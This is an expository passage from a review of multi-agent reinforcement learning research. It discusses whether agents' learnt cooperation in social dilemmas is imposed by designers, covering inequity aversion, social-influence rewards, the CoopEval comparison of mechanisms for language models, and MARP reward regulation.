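Researchers chose the conditions in which every agent described so far learnt, and small changes in those conditions often determined whether the agents cooperated. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if agents value the future enough, and the researchers set the discount factor, γ. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents learnt to punish defectors only when they profited from doing so. Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating once they knew what kind of partner they had. A sceptic can therefore call learnt cooperation a form of imposed cooperation, in which the authority makes defection unprofitable by choosing rewards, discount factors, partners and information before the agents start, instead of by fining defectors.

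Researchers can also select for cooperation by discarding designs that produce defectors, much as natural selection removes defectors from a population. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose one of 27 configurations, and Duque and colleagues used the best of ten training runs in Harvest. A report that agents learnt to cooperate may therefore mean only that the researchers searched until they found agents that did.

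### Rewards that take others into account

The objection is hardest to answer when a designer changes what the agents find rewarding. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that economists use for people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i receives a payoff r_i but learns from

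U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where the sums run over all other agents j. The weight α measures envy, a penalty for having less than others, and β measures guilt, a penalty for having more. In the running example, a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets −1, a gap of 4. The row player therefore learns from these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
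|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 − 4α |
| **Defect** | 3 − 4β | 0 |

If the guilt weight β is above 0.25, an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting it. Defecting is still the best response to a defector, and envy makes cooperating with one even less attractive, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the weights. Guilt this strong therefore turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. A large enough fine removes the mutual-defection equilibrium.

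In Cleanup and Harvest, agents eat at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of reward that fade with time. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That guilt weight is too small to change the one-round game, where exploiting a cooperator would still be worth 2.8. But in a longer game, the penalty recurs at every step until the total has faded. If totals faded by 2.5 per cent per step, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, an apple that put an agent ahead of everyone else would lead to a total guilt penalty of about 2, twice the apple's own reward.

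In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learnt to cooperate, with two of them regularly clearing the river. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could protect the apples by fining agents that ate too many. The fines also destroyed much of the group's reward, since each one took 50 from its target and 1 from the agent that imposed it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits disappeared. The penalties apparently work as an early warning, because they come long before the damage to the apples.

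The agents still had to learn how to clean, harvest and fine one another. But the designers supplied the motive, let every agent see the others' rewards, and decided how many agents would be given guilt or envy. In a separate test, agents with guilt gave apples away even when this could only reduce their own supply, so they were not egoists in Axelrod's sense.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined fairness with a direct concern for the other agent's reward. For two agents with positive expected future rewards, each learns from

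u = [w · R_self^ρ + (1 − w) · R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here w is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger dislike of inequality. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent with these settings assigns a value of 2 to an outcome where each player gets 2, and a value of 2.2 to one where it gets 1 and its partner gets 3, so it prefers the unequal outcome that favours its partner.

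Both agents did a fair share of the cleaning in nine of ten runs of a harder Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time. This happened in two runs with inequity-averse agents and in none with agents that learnt from the pair's average reward. The average-reward agents always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider, so a shared goal was not enough to make them share the work. Wei and colleagues chose w and ρ by searching over values, and needed a different ρ for Harvest. They compared the methods in Harvest on a single random seed.

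A social reward can be defined without reference to anyone's welfare. In Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues' *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents earn a bonus for influencing what others do. The bonus is based on two probability distributions over the partner's actions, one given what the agent did and the other averaged over everything the agent could have done. Its size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much they differ.

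Suppose a partner cooperates 90 per cent of the time after the agent cooperates and 10 per cent after it defects, and the agent does each equally often. The partner's average is then 50 per cent, and the bonus for cooperating is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The bonus for defecting is also 0.37, so it does not directly favour cooperation. The agent would get no bonus if its partner ignored it.

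Agents with this bonus nevertheless collected more in Cleanup and Harvest than ordinary learners. They also beat the previous best group scores of 275 and 750, which Jaques and colleagues take from the work on inequity aversion. In one run of Cleanup, an agent learnt to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there were apples they could not see. Influence seems to have helped by making agents' actions more informative to others. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways in other settings, and that the result may depend on how strongly the designer weights the bonus.

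The first version of the method needed access to the other agents' policies. In a later version, each agent learnt to predict the others from their visible actions. No version needed access to the other agents' rewards, so the designer had to arrange less sharing of information than for inequity aversion.

All these experiments gave social motives to agents that one team controlled. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) mixed different motives in populations of 16 Q-learners, which played a partner-choice game like that of Anastassacos and colleagues. Utilitarian agents learnt from the sum of both players' payoffs. Kind agents got a reward of 5 whenever they cooperated, and norm-following agents lost 5 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in its last game. Another type valued equal payoffs, four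 types had antisocial motives, and selfish agents learnt from their own payoffs. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

Cooperation reached about 70 per cent where most agents were utilitarian or kind, and about 60 per cent where most followed the norm. The norm-followers cooperated almost all the time but often chose aggressive partners, which exploited them. They may have chosen these partners because an agent could not incur the penalty, even by accident, with a partner that had just defected.

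In most of the populations, selfish learners usually defected. Their cooperation fell to 10 per cent among utilitarians and was highest, at nearly 40 per cent, where most agents valued equality. Those agents cooperated about as often. A designer who gives half a population a social motive therefore cannot count on the selfish learners to cooperate too.

### What each method leaves to learning

The methods differ in where the designer's work lies.

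| Method | Did researchers alter rewards? | What agents shared in training | Who chose the partners | Left to learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning planner (Baumann) | Yes, with bonuses and penalties | Players' parameters and expected rewards, with the planner | Researchers | What to pay; whether to cooperate |
| Contracts (Christoffersen and colleagues) | Only if all agents signed | Contract terms; in the theory, the full state of the game | Researchers | What to offer, accept and do |
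| Evolved inner rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, through selection | Everyone's recent rewards | Researchers | How to act |
| Hughes and colleagues: inequity aversion | Yes, with guilt and envy | Everyone's recent rewards | Researchers | How to act |
| Jaques and colleagues: social influence | Yes, with a bonus for influence | Actions; in one version, policies | Researchers | How to act and signal |
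| Paid punishment (Dasgupta and Musolesi) | Yes, for justified punishment | Past conduct | Researchers; agents in some groups | Whom to punish; whether to cooperate |
| DRIVE (Altmann and colleagues) | Yes, by a fixed exchange rule | Reported rewards | Researchers | How to act |
| LOLA (Foerster and colleagues) | No | Partner's parameters, or estimates of them | Researchers | A strategy, under a given update rule |
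| Advantage Alignment (Duque and colleagues) | No, but the partner's gains affected each action's score | Partner's rewards | Researchers | A strategy, under a given update rule |
| Self-play (Bertrand and colleagues) | No | One table of estimates | Researchers | Every move, from optimistic starting estimates |
| Mixed partners (Weis and colleagues) | No | Only the moves in play | Researchers | How to recognise and answer a partner |
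| Partner choice (Anastassacos and colleagues) | No | Everyone's last move | Agents | Whom to pick; whether to cooperate |
| Repeated donation game (Geng and colleagues) | No | Both players' last moves | Researchers | Every move |

The table supports part of the sceptic's case. Researchers almost always decided who met whom, and those who did not change the rewards often helped the agents in another way. LOLA agents had inside information about their opponents, Bertrand and colleagues' two players shared a Q-table, and Weis and colleagues supplied a wide range of partners. Geng and colleagues' repeated game needed the least design, requiring only that two agents meet again, see each other's last moves and value future rewards.

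### Setting conditions and dictating conduct

However, if every behaviour that depends on the designer's choices counts as imposed, then learnt defection is imposed too. Researchers also chose the payoffs of the one-round game in which agents learn to defect, yet nobody calls that defection imposed. Every learner needs rewards, partners and something to observe, so whether behaviour is imposed depends on how far the designer's choices determine it.

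Cooperation among Tennant and colleagues' kind agents is almost entirely the designer's work, because the designer rewards them directly for a particular move. A fine larger than the cost of cooperating is similar, since it leaves cooperation as the only equilibrium. In the repeated donation game at γ = 0.9, by contrast, constant defection, permanent retaliation and win-stay-lose-shift are all stable. The designer of that game makes cooperation possible, but the agents' learning determines whether they reach it.

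It also matters whether an owner who cared only about the game's payoffs would keep the designer's setting. An owner interested in long-run earnings has a reason to choose a high discount factor and, given Foerster and colleagues' comparison, to choose LOLA over naive learning. But an owner with one guilty agent among many in the one-round game could remove its guilt and earn 3 instead of 2. If other owners did the same and nobody stopped them, cooperation would collapse. Hughes and colleagues report a similar weakness. Their guilty agents were easy to exploit and cooperated successfully only when they made up most of the group.

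By this standard, cooperation through guilt needs a continuing authority, but cooperation through reciprocity may not. Some of the conditions for reciprocity exist without a designer who wants cooperation. Competing sellers, for example, meet repeatedly and can see each other's prices because of how their market works. They do not normally share their rewards or parameters, so methods that need this information are much further from the conditions that independent agents would face.

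### Comparing mechanisms directly

Most studies compare agents given one form of help in sustaining cooperation with agents given none. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms on the same six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four one-round dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which a player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other player. Each model was prompted to maximize its own points.

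The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. With reputation, players changed partners but saw records of past play. With contracts, points moved between players depending on their actions. With mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan.

A mediator can solve the running example without changing any payoffs. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating and at most 0 by refusing. If the partner does not delegate, delegating is still at least as good as any other choice.

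Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. For reputation, their proof rules out empty threats only when the records also cover the partners' earlier partners. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proofs don't establish which mechanism works best. In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn most.

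| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half its games, excluding the public goods game. It had cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials, and the instruction to maximize points may explain some of the difference.

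Contracts and mediation worked best while weaker players were common, but repetition did nearly as well once users had switched to better players. Repetition doesn't require anyone to enforce a contract or carry out a mediator's plan. A designer may therefore need enforcement less as agents get better at the game, contrary to the argument that better learning makes authority more necessary.

The averages don't show how unequally the models scored. With all models equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56. Under reputation, models cooperated more when another round was less likely, although this should weaken their reason to cooperate, so they were probably not responding to the incentives that the theory describes.

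The models did some of the design work. Each proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted, and one good proposal was often enough. But Tewolde and colleagues chose the kinds of mechanism and made the contracts binding. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the results are reliable mainly as averages. The models learnt nothing from their payoffs. The last column shows which of six fixed models would spread, so it is evidence more about selection among agents than about learning.

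### The case for regulating the outcome

If designers already influence so much, they could aim for the outcome they want. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) argue for this, instead of only watching what emerges, in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* They point out that people usually judge a society by group results, such as equality or sustainability, while an agent needs a reward for each action. Translating group results into rewards by hand requires many assumptions, and agents may exploit any mistake.

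Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), learns the translation. After each episode, a program scores the whole group on a chosen measure. A shared neural network then learns to predict a reward for each observation and action, so that the predicted rewards add up to more in the better of two episodes. If the totals are s₁ and s₂, the network's probability that the first episode is better is

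e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give 88 per cent. The agents learn from these predicted rewards alone. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also fitted a reward to ranked episodes, but added it to each agent's own consumption.

Caftory and colleagues tested MARP on five agents in Harvest. Agents rewarded for their own apples and trained with PPO, a common policy gradient method, stripped the resource and never recovered. MARP agents avoided this in all five runs of each version. In the version that compared whole groups, the network learnt to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with neighbours, although the researchers had not given it information about how apples grow back. When they scored groups on efficiency multiplied by equality, the agents became more equal without becoming less efficient.

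This is good evidence that a designer can steer a group towards a chosen result, but weaker evidence that such steering is necessary. Caftory and colleagues also used a neural-network form of Q-learning to train agents that were rewarded for their own apples. In the single run they report, these agents first overharvested and then recovered, as in Perolat and colleagues' earlier work, though they needed many more training steps. Whether ordinary reward learning failed in this game therefore depended on the learning rule.

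MARP also requires control over every agent's reward. An owner who wanted more apples could instead reward an agent for its own consumption, and the experiment did not include such an agent. The designer must still choose which measure to optimise. When the researchers optimised efficiency alone, equality steadily fell in one version. They present MARP as a proof of concept and note that human judges would be less consistent than their scoring program.

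No study yet compares these approaches on equal terms. Researchers could give the same learners the same game and amount of training, and vary only the help they receive: repeated meetings, varied partners, a learning-aware update rule, a social reward, contracts or a regulated reward. For each kind of help, they would need to report how many settings they tried, what private information it used, and how the rewards were divided. They could then withdraw the help, let the agents keep learning from their own payoffs, and replace one of them with a selfish newcomer. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed when Baumann's planner was withdrawn. Most of the other methods in the table have not been tested this way.
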